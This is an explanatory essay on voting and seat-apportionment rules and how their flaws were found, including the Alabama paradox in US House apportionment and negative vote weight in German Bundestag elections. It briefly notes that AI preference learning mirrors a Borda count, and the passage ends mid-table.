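# Why flaws in formal aggregation rules go undetected, and what finds them

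## What is an aggregation rule, and what counts as a flaw in one?

An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes the preferences or votes of many people and returns one outcome, such as a single winner, a ranking of all the options, or a division of seats among parties or states. Countries use aggregation rules to elect presidents and parliaments, and committees use them to choose whom to hire. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of these rules. Two Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, pioneered it in the eighteenth century, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field took off only in the twentieth, with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black.

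Definitions of "aggregation rule" vary. The glossary of *Social Choice Theory*, in the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science, limits the term to methods that turn individual preferences into a collective preference relation. This excludes the formulas that divide seats in a legislature. A wider definition that includes them is more useful, because they have some of the best-documented flaws.

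### A majority cycle in seventeen ballots

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has 17 voters rank three candidates, A, B and C. The full list of their ballots is a profile:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |

When the candidates are compared two at a time, A beats B by 11 votes to 6, and B beats C by 12 to 5. C nevertheless beats A by 9 to 8, which creates a majority cycle. Every voter's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only because a different majority decides each contest. Only the six voters in the top row belong to both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C. The two voters in the bottom row also prefer A to C, but that makes eight, one short of a majority.

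Three voters are enough to produce a cycle, if one ranks the candidates A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The rule must still return a result, but whichever candidate wins, a majority would have preferred another.

Borda's answer was to award points by position. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below, so with three candidates a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. On the 17 ballots, A has six first places and seven second places, for a total of 19 points. B has 18 and C has 14, so A wins by one point.

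Instant-runoff voting, also called the alternative vote, ranked-choice voting or the Hare rule, elects a candidate who has more than half of the first choices. If nobody does, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next remaining name on it. This repeats until somebody has a majority. The rule derives from the single transferable vote, which Carl Andræ in Denmark and Thomas Hare in England proposed independently in 1855 and 1857, according to Felsenthal's *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (2010). Australia elects its House of Representatives by instant runoff. On the 17 ballots, A and B have six first choices each and C has five. C drops out, C's five ballots go to A, and A beats B by 11 to 6.

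### What people ask of a rule

Borda, Condorcet and their nineteenth-century successors studied how particular procedures behaved. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a procedure might need and asked which procedures had them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains. Such a property, stated precisely, is an axiom. A rule satisfies an axiom only if it has the property on every possible profile, so a single exception counts as a failure, however unlikely it is in practice.

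A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Many theorists want a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, because if any other option wins, a majority would vote to replace it with the Condorcet winner. The 17 ballots have no Condorcet winner, but A would have been the Condorcet winner if just one of the four voters in the third row had ranked A above C.

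A rule has monotonicity if ranking a winner higher never makes it lose. Without it, voters cannot trust that supporting a candidate helps the candidate. Instant runoff lacks monotonicity. If the two voters in the bottom row move A, the winner, from second place to first, A has 8 first choices, C has 5 and B has 4. B, whom A could beat, now drops out instead of C. All four of B's ballots go to C, and C beats A by 9 to 8.

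Participation is the property that voting sincerely never gives a voter a worse result than staying at home. A rule without it can give some people a reason not to vote. This flaw is called the no-show paradox, and instant runoff has it too. In the altered ballots, where C won, eight voters rank A first, B second and C last, so they got their worst possible result. If five of them had stayed at home, A would have had only three first choices and been eliminated. Those three ballots would have passed to B, who would have beaten C by 7 to 5. If the five then returned one at a time, at some point a single voter's arrival would change the winner from B to C.

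A rule satisfies Pareto optimality if, whenever everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher too. This is desirable because there is no conflict to settle when everyone agrees. The requirement seems weak, and the Borda count easily satisfies it, but a procedure that parliaments often use to choose among versions of a bill does not. Members vote between two versions, drop the loser, and then vote between the winner and the next version. The final choice can be a version that every member likes less than one already rejected.

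Clones are near-identical options that voters rank next to one another. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone does not change the result, except possibly which clone wins. Without this property, the outcome depends on how many copies of an option are on the ballot. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with an election for class treasurer. Tideman, aged 12, was running against Michelle and, after a quick calculation, nominated her best friend, Charlotte. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11.

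Similar candidates hurt each other in that plurality example, but they can help each other under the Borda count. Suppose a candidate B2 joins the race and all 17 voters rank B2 immediately below B. B gains a point from every voter, rising from 18 to 35. A gains a point only from the 11 voters who rank A above B, rising from 19 to 30. B now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about A, B or C. Under instant runoff, B2 would have no first choices and would drop out at once, and A would still win. Tideman gives a general argument that, ties aside, instant runoff is independent of clones.

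### Avoidable failures, trade-offs and errors

Felsenthal defines a voting paradox as an undesirable outcome that at least some people may at first find surprising or counter-intuitive. This definition is broad, since almost any result will surprise somebody. In a stricter sense, a flaw is behaviour in a rule that defeats its proposer's purpose, whether or not another rule avoids it.

The difference matters in the oldest dispute in the field. Condorcet constructed an example with 81 voters in which A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C by 60 to 21, yet B wins the Borda count by 109 points to 101. No system that awards points by position can elect A on these ballots unless it gives more points for second place than for first. Condorcet's followers regard this as a serious defect in every such system. The mathematician Donald Saari disagrees, pointing out that 33 of the voters form perfectly balanced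 cycles, so their opinions arguably cancel out. Of the other 48 voters, 28 put B first and 20 put A first.

Nobody has settled that argument. Tideman reports Borda's rationale as being that each candidate a voter ranks below another should add equally to the estimate of the higher candidate's merit. By that standard, Borda's rule does not fail when it elects B from Condorcet's 81 ballots, but it does fail in the clone example, because B's score nearly doubles without any new evidence about B's merit.

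Many flaws are avoidable, meaning that some other rule lacks them. Instant runoff avoids the Borda count's problem with clones. Under the Borda count, moving a candidate up a ballot can only add to that candidate's points and take points from others, so it avoids instant runoff's failure of monotonicity. An avoidable flaw is a reason to look for a different rule, though the replacement may have flaws of its own.

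Other failures are trade-offs that no rule escapes. An impossibility theorem proves that no rule of a given kind can have all of certain properties. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists is open to the no-show paradox. Similarly, no seat allocation method that looks only at populations can both keep every state within one seat of its exact share and always prevent a fast-growing state from losing a seat to a slow-growing one, a result that Tufts University's *Apportionment Notes* (2016) credit to Michel Balinski and Peyton Young. A trade-off can still defeat a rule's purpose, and the people who adopt the rule may not know they are accepting one. But criticizing a trade-off only makes sense if the critic has a view about which property to give up.

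Errors in carrying out a sound rule are distinct from flaws in the rule itself. In November 2022 Alameda County in California held an instant-runoff election for a seat on the Oakland school board and certified Nick Resnick as the winner. Some voters had left their first ranking blank, and the county's software should have immediately counted their second ranking as a first. In *Ranked-Choice Voting Tally*, the Alameda County Registrar of Voters acknowledges that the software was configured incorrectly. With the right setting the winner was Mike Hutchinson, who had originally finished third. Two groups that favour ranked-choice voting found the mistake while auditing the results, according to Ballotpedia's *Tallying error in Oakland, Calif., led to inaccurate election results* (2023).

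A recount under the correct procedure exposes an error like Oakland's, but not an avoidable failure or a trade-off, because those come from the rule itself and occur even when officials count correctly. A flaw that goes unnoticed for decades is usually one of these last two kinds.

### Four dates for one discovery

A flaw's discovery can have several correct dates. One person notices it, perhaps without writing anything down. Somebody publishes it. It becomes widely known, sometimes much later, among the people who work on such rules or use them. At some point, the people with the power to act on it do so or decide not to.

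Even the Oakland error was found and corrected on different dates. The election was on 8 November 2022, and the registrar acknowledged the mistake fifty days later, on 28 December. Resnick took office anyway on 9 January 2023. Ballotpedia's *Mike Hutchinson (California)* records that a judge declared Hutchinson the winner on 6 March. Acting on the error therefore took longer than finding it, although nobody had to change the rule.

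For flaws in the rules themselves, the dates can be much further apart. Condorcet published the majority cycle in 1785, but Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, apparently did not know of that work when he devised a voting rule to deal with cycles in 1876. The clone problem is even harder to date. Tideman exploited it as a child and published a formal definition in 1987. By then, as Tideman acknowledges, people had long recognised that instant runoff avoids vote splitting, and two other papers then in preparation contained closely related definitions.

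Two measures make such histories easier to compare. The detection lag is the time from a rule's proposal or adoption to the first recorded notice of a flaw. The action lag is the time from that notice to the rule's repair or abandonment.

The starting date of a detection lag can shift by years depending on which event is counted. Borda presented the points system to the French Royal Academy of Sciences in 1770, but the paper was not printed until 1784, and an institution's adoption of the system would give yet another date. A recorded notice of a flaw shows only that somebody had seen it by then, so the measured detection lag may be too long and the action lag that follows it too short. An action lag may also never end, because when the flaw is a trade-off, people can reasonably look at the alternatives and keep the rule they have.

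The same questions apply to artificial intelligence. An alignment target is a proposal for what an AI system should aim at. If the system is to serve many people who disagree, the target has to contain an aggregation rule, whether or not its author thinks of it as one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard method of learning to score a model's answers from people's comparisons ranks the answers exactly as a Borda count would under idealised conditions, and that it is sensitive to clones in the same way.

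## How was the flaw in Hamilton's method for dividing seats in Congress found?

Under the US Constitution, each state's share of the seats in the House of Representatives must follow its share of the population, and every state must have at least one seat. A state's exact share, called its quota, is its population divided by the national population and multiplied by the number of seats. Quotas are almost never whole numbers, so Congress needs a rule for rounding them.

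Alexander Hamilton, the first Secretary of the Treasury, defended one such rule in a letter to George Washington. Under this rule, each state first receives the whole number of seats in its quota, or one seat if that number is zero. Any seats left over go, one each, to the states whose quotas have the largest fractional parts.

### A larger house and a lost seat

Young (2004), in *Fairness in Apportionment*, gives an example with three states:

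| State | Population | Quota of 21 seats | Seats | Quota of 22 seats | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,270,000 | 14.24 | 14 | 14.92 | 15 |
| B | 1,230,000 | 2.41 | 3 | 2.52 | 2 |
| C | 2,220,000 | 4.35 | 4 | 4.56 | 5 |

With 21 seats, the whole numbers add up to 20. B has the largest fraction, so it gets the last seat. With 22 seats, the whole numbers still add up to 20, but A and C have the two largest fractions, so they get the last two seats. B drops from three seats to two, even though the house has grown and the populations haven't changed.

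The extra seat raises every quota in proportion to population. A's quota goes up by 0.68, C's by 0.21 and B's by 0.11. All three fractions rise, but A's and C's overtake B's. This is the Alabama paradox, in which a state loses a seat because the total number of seats increases while all populations stay the same.

### Jefferson's method and a bias in plain sight

Congress passed the first apportionment bill on 23 March 1792, according to Balinski and Young's *The Jefferson Method of Apportionment* (1976), though several histories date it to 1791. The bill divided 120 seats just as Hamilton's method would. By luck, rounding each state's share to the nearest whole number also gave 120, so nothing about the result looked odd. The bill listed each state's seats without setting a rule for future apportionments. Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, suspected that this was deliberate, "lest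 it might not suit on another occasion".

Washington sided with Jefferson and vetoed the bill on 5 April 1792, the first presidential veto. Later that month, Congress adopted Jefferson's own method with a divisor of 33,000, which produced a House of 105. The method divides every state's population by a common divisor and drops the fractions, raising or lowering the divisor until the seats add up to the intended total. Virginia, the home state of Jefferson and Washington, had a quota of 18.31 and received 19 seats, where Hamilton's method would have given it 18.

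Dropping fractions hurts small states more than large ones. A state with a quotient of 40.5 loses about 1 per cent of its entitlement, while a state with 1.5 loses a third. It is unclear who understood this in 1792. Willcox, in *Last Words on the Apportionment Problem*, reports that nobody raised it in the lengthy House debate. Young thinks Jefferson doubtless knew.

The bias became obvious because it kept recurring. Delaware's quota was above 1.5 in each of the first five censuses, yet it received only one seat in four of the five apportionments. Over those five apportionments, Delaware's quotas totaled 8.5 and its seats 6, while New York's quotas totaled 123.6 and its seats 128. Anyone could check these figures against the official results, and New England had a motive to do so because its share of the House was shrinking.

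In 1832 John Quincy Adams, by then a congressman from Massachusetts, proposed rounding every fraction up, which would have given small states an advantage in the House. As a compromise, Senator Daniel Webster proposed using a common divisor but rounding each quotient to the nearest whole number. Congress did not adopt Webster's method until 1842, fifty years after it had chosen Jefferson's.

### Why Hamilton's method came back

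The practical drawback of Webster's method, Willcox explains, was that nobody then knew how to find the divisor that would yield a particular number of seats. One of Webster's own statements of the rule would have produced a House of 241 when the bill called for 240. Congress avoided the difficulty in 1842 by naming a divisor and accepting whatever total came out.

In 1850 Congress wanted to hold the House at 233 members, so it needed a method that always produced a chosen total. Samuel Vinton, a congressman from Ohio, proposed one that was Hamilton's method under another name, and it became law that May.

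The Alabama paradox appears only when someone compares the apportionments for two house sizes, so checking a single apportionment under Hamilton's method could not have revealed it. The 1850 law was supposed to keep the house size constant.

After the Civil War, Congress went back to enlarging the House. According to Willcox, the Superintendent of the Census then began sending Congress tables after each census that showed the apportionment for every House size, from the existing one up to one at which no state would lose a seat. Members wanted the figures for the upcoming bargaining.

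### Seaton's tables

After the 1880 census, C. W. Seaton, the chief clerk of the Census Office, used Hamilton's method to calculate how seats would be divided for every House size from 275 to 350. WhyDoMath's *Political Calculus* dates Congress's request for these calculations to 1881. Up to 299 seats, each added seat went to one state and no state lost any. At 300, Alabama fell from eight seats to seven, and Illinois and Texas gained one each, because their fractions had overtaken Alabama's, just as A's and C's overtake B's in the example above.

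Seaton reported this in a letter to Congress, which Young quotes. Seaton called the result "conclusive proof that the process employed in obtaining it is defective".

The flaw was found by accident, when Hamilton's method was run 76 times on the same populations for political reasons. Earlier Congresses had also compared many alternatives, and Balinski and Young describe members debating one divisor after another. But those Congresses were using Jefferson's method, which does not have this flaw, so no number of trials would have revealed it.

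Seaton may not have been the first to see the effect. JWR (2006) says in the lecture notes *Apportionment* that it first appeared after the 1870 census, when Rhode Island would have had two seats in a House of 270 but one in a House of 280. Caulfield gives the same figures in *Apportioning Representatives in the United States Congress*, but only as a worked example. JWR took the claim from another set of course notes, and neither author cites a document from the 1870s in which anyone remarks on Rhode Island. The state lost nothing in practice, because the U.S. Congress passed an act in February 1872 that set the House at 283 and gave Rhode Island two seats. If the census office was already sending its tables by then, they may have contained the evidence without anyone noticing.

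Seaton's letter also refers to "the so-called 'Alabama' paradox", which suggests that the name was already in use. But Alabama's drop from eight seats to seven comes from the 1880 population figures, so the name is probably not much older than that census. Perhaps colleagues or congressmen had been discussing the result while Seaton was still preparing the tables.

Seaton's letter of 1881 is the first known record of anyone noticing the flaw. If it was the first, the flaw took 89 years to detect counting from the vetoed bill, or 31 years counting from the law of 1850.

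### Why repair took another thirty years

A remedy was already available in 1881. Jefferson's and Webster's methods cannot produce the Alabama paradox, because they add seats only by lowering the common divisor. This raises every state's quotient, so no state can lose a seat.

Congress kept Hamilton's method and chose House sizes that avoided its flaw. It settled on 325 seats after the 1880 census and 356 after the 1890 census. Caulfield notes that Hamilton's and Webster's methods agree at both sizes. According to the Congressional Record (1901), the House heard that 356 was chosen because it was "the number first reached between 332 and 375" that let every state keep its seats. To find these sizes, Congress used the same kind of table that had exposed the flaw. As long as no state lost a seat, few members had a reason to demand a new law.

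Congress also did not feel strictly bound by the method. In May 1872, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, it added nine seats for particular states to the 283 it had approved in February. Young calculates that if Congress had applied the method as the law prescribed, Samuel Tilden would have beaten Rutherford Hayes in the 1876 presidential election. Congress's departure from the method was not a flaw in the method itself, but it suggests why a defect in the formula did not seem urgent to people who were prepared to negotiate the result.

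This approach broke down after the 1900 census. The new tables covered every size from 350 to 400, and Maine's fourth seat kept appearing and disappearing:

| House size | 350–382 | 383–385 | 386 | 387–388 | 389–390 | 391–400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's seats | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

In the tables, Colorado had three seats at every House size except 357, where it had two. Albert Hopkins of Illinois, who chaired the House committee on the census, proposed a House of 357 seats. Maine would also have lost a seat, and Representative Littlefield of Maine said, "God help the State of Maine when mathematics reach for her".

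According to the Congressional Record, Hopkins answered complaints about the paradoxes by telling the House that a different divisor gives a different quotient every time, and that the paradoxes came from running through the House sizes from 350 to 400. He was blaming the paradoxes on the calculation that had revealed them. His explanation fails because Webster's method also uses a different divisor for each House size, yet it never takes a seat from a state as the House grows.

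Congress rejected the proposal and enlarged the House to 386 so that no state would lose a seat. Maine kept four seats, although Hamilton's method would have given it three at that size, so Congress had in effect abandoned the method. The 1850 statute remained law until 1911, when Webster's method replaced it. By then Congress had received tables that applied Webster's method to a chosen number of seats, which removed the practical advantage that had brought Hamilton's method back. The action lag was therefore 20 years until Congress abandoned the method in practice and 30 until it passed a new statute.

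### Two more paradoxes

Fixing the House at 435 seats, as Congress has done for most of the past century, prevents the Alabama paradox but not the population paradox, in which a state that is losing people takes a seat from a state that is gaining them. Young illustrates this by supposing that Congress had used Hamilton's method in both 1960 and 1961. North Dakota was shrinking, and Pennsylvania was growing, though more slowly than the country. North Dakota's quota would have slipped from 1.541 to 1.519, and Pennsylvania's from 27.576 to 27.350. Pennsylvania's fraction would have fallen much further because a given percentage change moves a large state's quota by more. North Dakota would therefore have taken a seat from Pennsylvania.

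A milder version involves two growing states. According to *Apportionment in the 19th Century* (Procaccia, 2025), Virginia grew by 1.06 per cent and Maine by 0.7 per cent in the year after the 1900 census, yet Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine. The transfer was hypothetical, since Congress does not redistribute seats every year.

The new-states paradox was discovered when Oklahoma joined the Union in 1907. Its population entitled it to five seats, so Congress enlarged the House from 386 to 391, which should have left the other states' seats unchanged. But when people recalculated the apportionment for 391 seats using Hamilton's method, New York lost a seat to Maine. Szpiro's *Brand new state, Brand new state* shows that New York's quota fell from 37.606 to 37.589 and Maine's from 3.595 to 3.594, just enough to put Maine's fraction ahead. Again, no seat moved,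 because Congress had already stopped using the method.

All three paradoxes arise because Hamilton's method ranks states by their fractions, and any change in the total population or the size of the house shifts the fractions of large states faster than those of small ones.

### Does today's method favour small states?

In 1911 Joseph Hill, chief statistician at the Census Bureau, proposed the method that Congress uses now. He wanted to make seats per person as equal as possible across states. By his rule, a seat should move from one state to another whenever that narrows the percentage gap between them in seats per person.

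In the 21-seat example, Webster's method gives A 15 seats and B 2. A then has 2.063 seats per million people and B has 1.626, a difference of 0.437. If a seat moves from A to B, the difference widens to 0.513 in B's favour, so by that measure A should keep the seat. But the percentage gap narrows from 26.9% to 26.6%, so Hill's method gives the seat to B.

Edward Huntington, a Harvard mathematician, proved in 1921 that there is always a division that meets Hill's test for every pair of states, and that it can be found with a common divisor. Hill's method differs from Webster's in its rounding point, which is the square root of the product of the two nearest whole numbers. The rounding point is 14.49 between 14 and 15 but 1.41 between 1 and 2, so small states need a smaller fraction to round up.

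Congress adopted Hill's method in 1941, when the choice affected exactly one seat. Hill's method gave it to Arkansas, a Democratic state, and Webster's gave it to Michigan, which leaned Republican. Every House Democrat outside Michigan voted for the change, and every Republican voted against it.

Committees of the National Academy of Sciences also endorsed Hill's method in 1929 and again in 1949, when John von Neumann was one of the signatories. Huntington had shown that only five methods could pass a pairwise test of this kind, and the mathematicians ranked the five by how much each helps small states. Hill's came third, so they described it as neutral. Young objects that being in the middle of a list does not make a method unbiased.

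Young instead applied the methods to all 22 censuses up to 2000, leaving out states with a quota below one half. On average, Hill's method would have given the smallest third of the states 3.6 per cent more seats than their quotas, while the discrepancy under Webster's method was less than 0.1 per cent. Willcox, a statistician at Cornell, had reached the same conclusion by 1915 by working through many sample cases by hand. Like Seaton, both men found by repeated calculation something that people arguing from general principles had missed.

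These results count strongly against the claim that Hill's method is neutral between large and small states, but they do not settle which method is fairest. Hill's method has the advantage of minimising the percentage gap between any two states, whether measured in seats per person or people per seat. JWR treats the choice among such measures as a value judgment. Even Willcox eventually proposed Adams's method, which helps small states more than Hill's does, because it would narrow the range of district sizes across all the states.

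### What the Balinski–Young theorem means for Hamilton's method

The four methods divide seats in the three-state example as follows, with the seats for A, B and C in that order:

| Method | 21 seats | 22 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | 14, 3, 4 | 15, 2, 5 |
| Jefferson | 15, 2, 4 | 16, 2, 4 |
| Webster | 15, 2, 4 | 15, 2, 5 |
| Hill | 14, 3, 4 | 15, 3, 4 |

Only Hamilton's method takes a seat away from a state as the house grows. But Jefferson's method gives state A 16 of the 22 seats when its exact share, or quota, is 14.92. Hamilton's method can never do that, because it satisfies the quota rule, which means it always gives a state its quota rounded down or up.

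The Balinski–Young theorem shows that no method based only on populations can both obey the quota rule and avoid the population paradox. The American Mathematical Society outlines the proof in two steps.

The first step is to show that a method which responds sensibly to population changes must be a divisor method, like Jefferson's, Webster's or Hill's, which divides every state's population by a common divisor and rounds the results. Roughly, when two states compete for a seat, the decision must depend only on their own populations and the seats they already have, or changes elsewhere could reverse it. This amounts to giving each state a priority number and awarding the next seat to the state with the highest. Under Jefferson's method, for example, the number is the state's population divided by one more than its current seats. Hamilton's fractions do not work this way, because every state's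 quota depends on the national total.

The second step is that no divisor method always satisfies the quota rule. Suppose that 10 million people share 100 seats. One state has 9.3 million people, and five others have between 138,000 and 142,000 each. The large state's quota is exactly 93, and the others' quotas lie between 1.38 and 1.42. Rounding these quotas to the nearest whole number fills only 98 seats, so Webster's method lowers the divisor from 100,000 to about 98,400. The large state's quotient rises to 94.5, while the others stay below 1.45, so the large state gets 95 seats, two more than its quota.

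The theorem is compatible with a method that obeys the quota rule and avoids the Alabama paradox. Balinski and Young devised one in the 1970s, the "quota method", which never takes a seat from a state because the house has grown. Seaton was therefore right to call Hamilton's process defective, even if one insists on the quota rule. The quota method still suffers from the population paradox, so there is a trade-off between avoiding that paradox and obeying the quota rule. Anyone who thinks it worse for a state to receive two seats too many than for a shrinking state occasionally to gain one has a reason to accept the paradox. Young makes the opposite choice and would have Congress return to Webster's method.

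## Why could a vote cost a German party a seat for fifty years?

Germany divided the seats in its federal parliament, the Bundestag, by Jefferson's method (known there as d'Hondt) until 1987, by Hamilton's (Hare/Niemeyer) until 2008, and then by Webster's (Sainte-Laguë). Because of another part of the electoral law, a party could lose a seat by winning more votes, and neither change of method fixed this. Germans call the flaw *negatives Stimmgewicht*, or negative vote weight.

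Each voter casts two votes. The first elects a local member, and these members fill half of the Bundestag's regular seats. The second goes to a party and determines how many seats the party should have overall. Lübbert (2009), in *Negative Stimmgewichte und die Reform des Bundestags-Wahlrechts*, a briefing by the Bundestag's research service, explains how officials turned these votes into seats under the old law:

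1. They divided all the regular seats among the parties according to their second votes across the country.
2. They divided each party's seats among its lists of candidates in the 16 states, again according to second votes.
3. In each state, they subtracted the constituencies the party had won from the seats due to its list. Candidates from the list filled the rest.

Sometimes a party won more constituencies in a state than the seats its list was due. It kept the extra seats, known as overhang seats, and the Bundestag grew to make room for them.

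### Twenty votes fewer, one seat more

Suppose a parliament has 20 regular seats and two parties, Blue and Red, with 1,000 second votes each. Each party is due 10 seats. Blue won 460 of its votes in the state of East and 540 in West, so its lists there are due 4.6 and 5.4 seats, which both round to 5. But Blue won six constituencies in East and two in West. It keeps all six seats in East and gets five in West, for a total of 11.

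Now suppose that 20 Blue supporters in East vote for their local candidate as before but leave the second vote blank:

| Blue's second votes in East | Seats due to Blue nationally | Due to East | Due to West | Constituencies won in East | Blue's final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| 440 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Blue is still due 10 seats nationally, but its exact shares are now 4.49 in East and 5.51 in West, so one seat moves from the East list to the West list. Blue still has six members from East, because its six constituency winners there keep their seats whether the list is due five seats or four. The West list gains a member, so losing 20 votes gives Blue one more seat overall.

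Blue gains a seat if it loses between 19 and 95 votes in East. If it loses fewer, no seat moves. If it loses 96, its national entitlement drops to nine and its total returns to 11. This is a failure of monotonicity that affects a party's number of seats rather than the choice of a single winner.

### An entertaining absurdity

According to Lübbert, Germany introduced separate first and second votes in 1953, and linked state lists, with the two-stage division of seats, in 1957. Behnke says in *Die Lösung des Problems des negativen Stimmgewichts als notwendige Nebenbedingung zukünftiger Reformen des Wahlsystems* that every electoral law from 1953 to 2008 had the relevant features. But a seat can move between a party's state lists in this way only if the lists share a national total, so 1957 is the better starting date.

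Behnke credits the constitutional lawyer Hans Meyer with first pointing out the effect, in a 1994 article whose title refers to "the overhang and other entertaining things". Meyer treated it as an amusing by-product of overhang seats. Pappi and Herrmann (2010), in *Überhangmandate ohne negatives Stimmgewicht*, quote his example from the 1994 election: if the centre-right Christian Democratic Union (CDU) had won 4,000 fewer votes in Thuringia, one of its seats would have moved from its list there to its list in Hesse.

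The flaw therefore went unnoticed for 37 years, although for much of that time there was little to detect. The effect requires overhang seats, and only after reunification in 1990 did elections regularly produce them, about a dozen each time. In 1994 the CDU won twelve, more than any party had before.

Meyer also raised the effect at the Federal Constitutional Court, where he represented the state of Lower Saxony in a challenge to the overhang seats of 1994. He again used it to illustrate the strange things that overhang seats could do. The judges split four to four in 1997, so the challenge failed. Their decision mentioned the effect only briefly, according to Der Spiegel's *Der Charme des Partykillers* (2008).

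Wilko Zicht and Martin Fehndrich, who ran the electoral law website wahlrecht.de, coined the name later in the 1990s. Fehndrich described the effect in the popular science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* in February 1999. Meyer had noted it in print more than four years earlier, but Fehndrich's article reached readers outside the law journals. By 2004 Friedrich Pukelsheim, a mathematician at Augsburg, had published a remedy that takes constituency wins into account when dividing a party's seats among its state lists. *Das Kohärenzprinzip, angewandt auf den Deutschen Bundestag* presents the method as free of the effect and refers readers to Fehndrich's article.

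### The delayed vote in Dresden

Shortly before the general election of 18 September 2005, the far-right NPD's candidate in the constituency of Dresden I died. Officials postponed the vote there by two weeks and published the results from everywhere else in the meantime.

Normally everyone votes on the same day, and nobody can forecast the result precisely enough to know whether a vote will help or hurt. Experts had found the effect in many earlier elections, but only by recalculating the results afterwards. In Dresden, people could do the calculation before voting. Pappi and Herrmann report that Fehndrich published such a calculation on wahlrecht.de on 23 and 26 September, showing that the CDU would lose a list seat in another state if it received 42,000 or more second votes in Dresden I.

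The reason was the same as in the East and West example. In Saxony, which includes Dresden, the CDU had already won more constituencies than the number of seats its list was due. Enough extra second votes would have brought the Saxon list another seat, but that seat would have gone to a constituency winner who was entering parliament anyway. Another state's list would have lost a member. Behnke (2010), in *Negatives Stimmgewicht, Erfolgswert und Überhangmandate*, says this state would have been Saarland, whereas Fehndrich calculated that it would have been North Rhine-Westphalia. In either case, the CDU would have had one fewer seat nationally.

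The CDU had won about 50,000 second votes in the constituency in 2002. This time its supporters heard they should give their second votes to other parties, and many apparently did. Its candidate won the constituency with 57,931 first votes, but the party received only 38,208 second votes. Der Spiegel calculated that with another 3,387 second votes, the party would have won one seat fewer.

### The ruling of 2008

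Zicht and Fehndrich asked the Constitutional Court to review the election, as Nohlen records in *Erfolgswertgleichheit als fixe Idee*. Zicht was a mobile-phone technician who had given up a law degree and followed electoral law as a hobby. Meyer supported the case.

On 3 July 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the effect violated the constitution. According to its press release (2008), elections must be equal, which means every vote must be able to help the party it is cast for. They must also be direct, but voters could not tell whether they were electing their party's candidates or keeping one of them out.

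The judges rejected the defence that the effect was a rare accident. They found that it usually influenced the result when there were overhang seats, of which the 2005 election had produced 16. In Hamburg, for example, the Social Democrats (SPD) could have gained a seat in the Bundestag with about 19,500 fewer second votes. The court also held that Germany could combine proportional representation with local members without the effect, so the flaw was avoidable.

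In 1997 the same lawyer had told the court about the effect, and the court had done nothing about it. By 2008 the Dresden vote had shown the public that the effect could change how people voted. The legal question was also narrower, because the judges could condemn the effect without banning overhang seats. In 1997 it had been one argument against those seats, on which the judges were deadlocked. Behnke thinks the effect's name also helped, because it let people discuss the effect as a problem in its own right.

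Behnke also thinks the name is misleading, because no particular voter has a negative vote. All the party's ballots in a state look alike, and officials count them together. Voters in a state with overhang seats already have more than their share of influence, because their party holds more seats there than its second votes justify. When extra votes turn an overhang seat into an ordinary one, that excess shrinks, and the loss falls on the party's voters in another state. Behnke therefore has good reason to regard overhang seats as the larger distortion. But a CDU supporter in Dresden who wants the party to have as many seats as possible can still achieve that only by not voting for it, and Behnke accepts that the rule violates monotonicity.

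The court let the 2005 result stand and gave parliament until 30 June 2011 to change the law. It wanted to allow time for a thorough reform because the effect was closely tied to the whole system of allocating seats, which it called "virtually indecipherable for voters".

Germany therefore held the 2009 election under rules that its highest court had already found unconstitutional, and the effect recurred. The CDU was due 173 seats, and the last of them went to its list in Schleswig-Holstein, narrowly ahead of Lower Saxony. Behnke calculates that if the CDU had won 5,133 fewer votes in Schleswig-Holstein, that seat would have gone to Lower Saxony. The CDU already had an overhang seat in Schleswig-Holstein, so it would have kept all its members there and gained one seat overall.

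### The repair that failed

In 2011, the governing coalition of the CDU, its Bavarian sister party the CSU, and the liberal FDP introduced a bill that reversed the order in which seats were divided. Seats would go first to the states, based on how many people had voted in each, and then to the parties within each state. A party's state lists would no longer share a national total, so seats could not move between them in the old way.

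But the bill also reopened the problem by adding up the votes that each party had left over after the division in each state and awarding extra seats for them. On the 2009 results, the CDU would have earned two extra seats, which would have gone to the lists with the most leftover votes, in Saarland and Schleswig-Holstein. Both lists had overhang seats, so the extra seats would not have changed the party's total. With 1,462 fewer votes in Schleswig-Holstein, the CDU's leftover there would have fallen from 27,837 to 26,840, just below the 26,841 in Saxony-Anhalt. The extra seat would then have gone to Saxony-Anhalt, where the party had no overhang, and the CDU would have had 195 seats instead of 194.

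This example comes from an analysis the Interior Ministry supplied. Günter Krings, deputy chairman of the CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag, had asked the ministry to assess the competing bills before a committee hearing on 5 September. Hans-Heinrich von Knobloch, a department head at the ministry, sent him the results in *Wahlrechtsreform zur Beseitigung des sog. negativen Stimmgewichts* (Knobloch 2011), three days before the hearing. The calculations, dated 30 August, have no named author.

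The analysts generated 1,000 imaginary elections from the real results of 2005 and another 1,000 from those of 2009 by randomly varying the parties' votes, the turnout and the constituencies won. For each party in each state, they removed up to a fifth of its second votes, step by step, to see whether its national seat total ever rose. They also added up to a fifth to see whether it ever fell. With five parties, 16 states and two directions to test, one election could produce at most 160 such cases.

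| | Average cases per election, based on 2005 | Based on 2009 | Elections with at least one case, based on 2005 | Based on 2009 |
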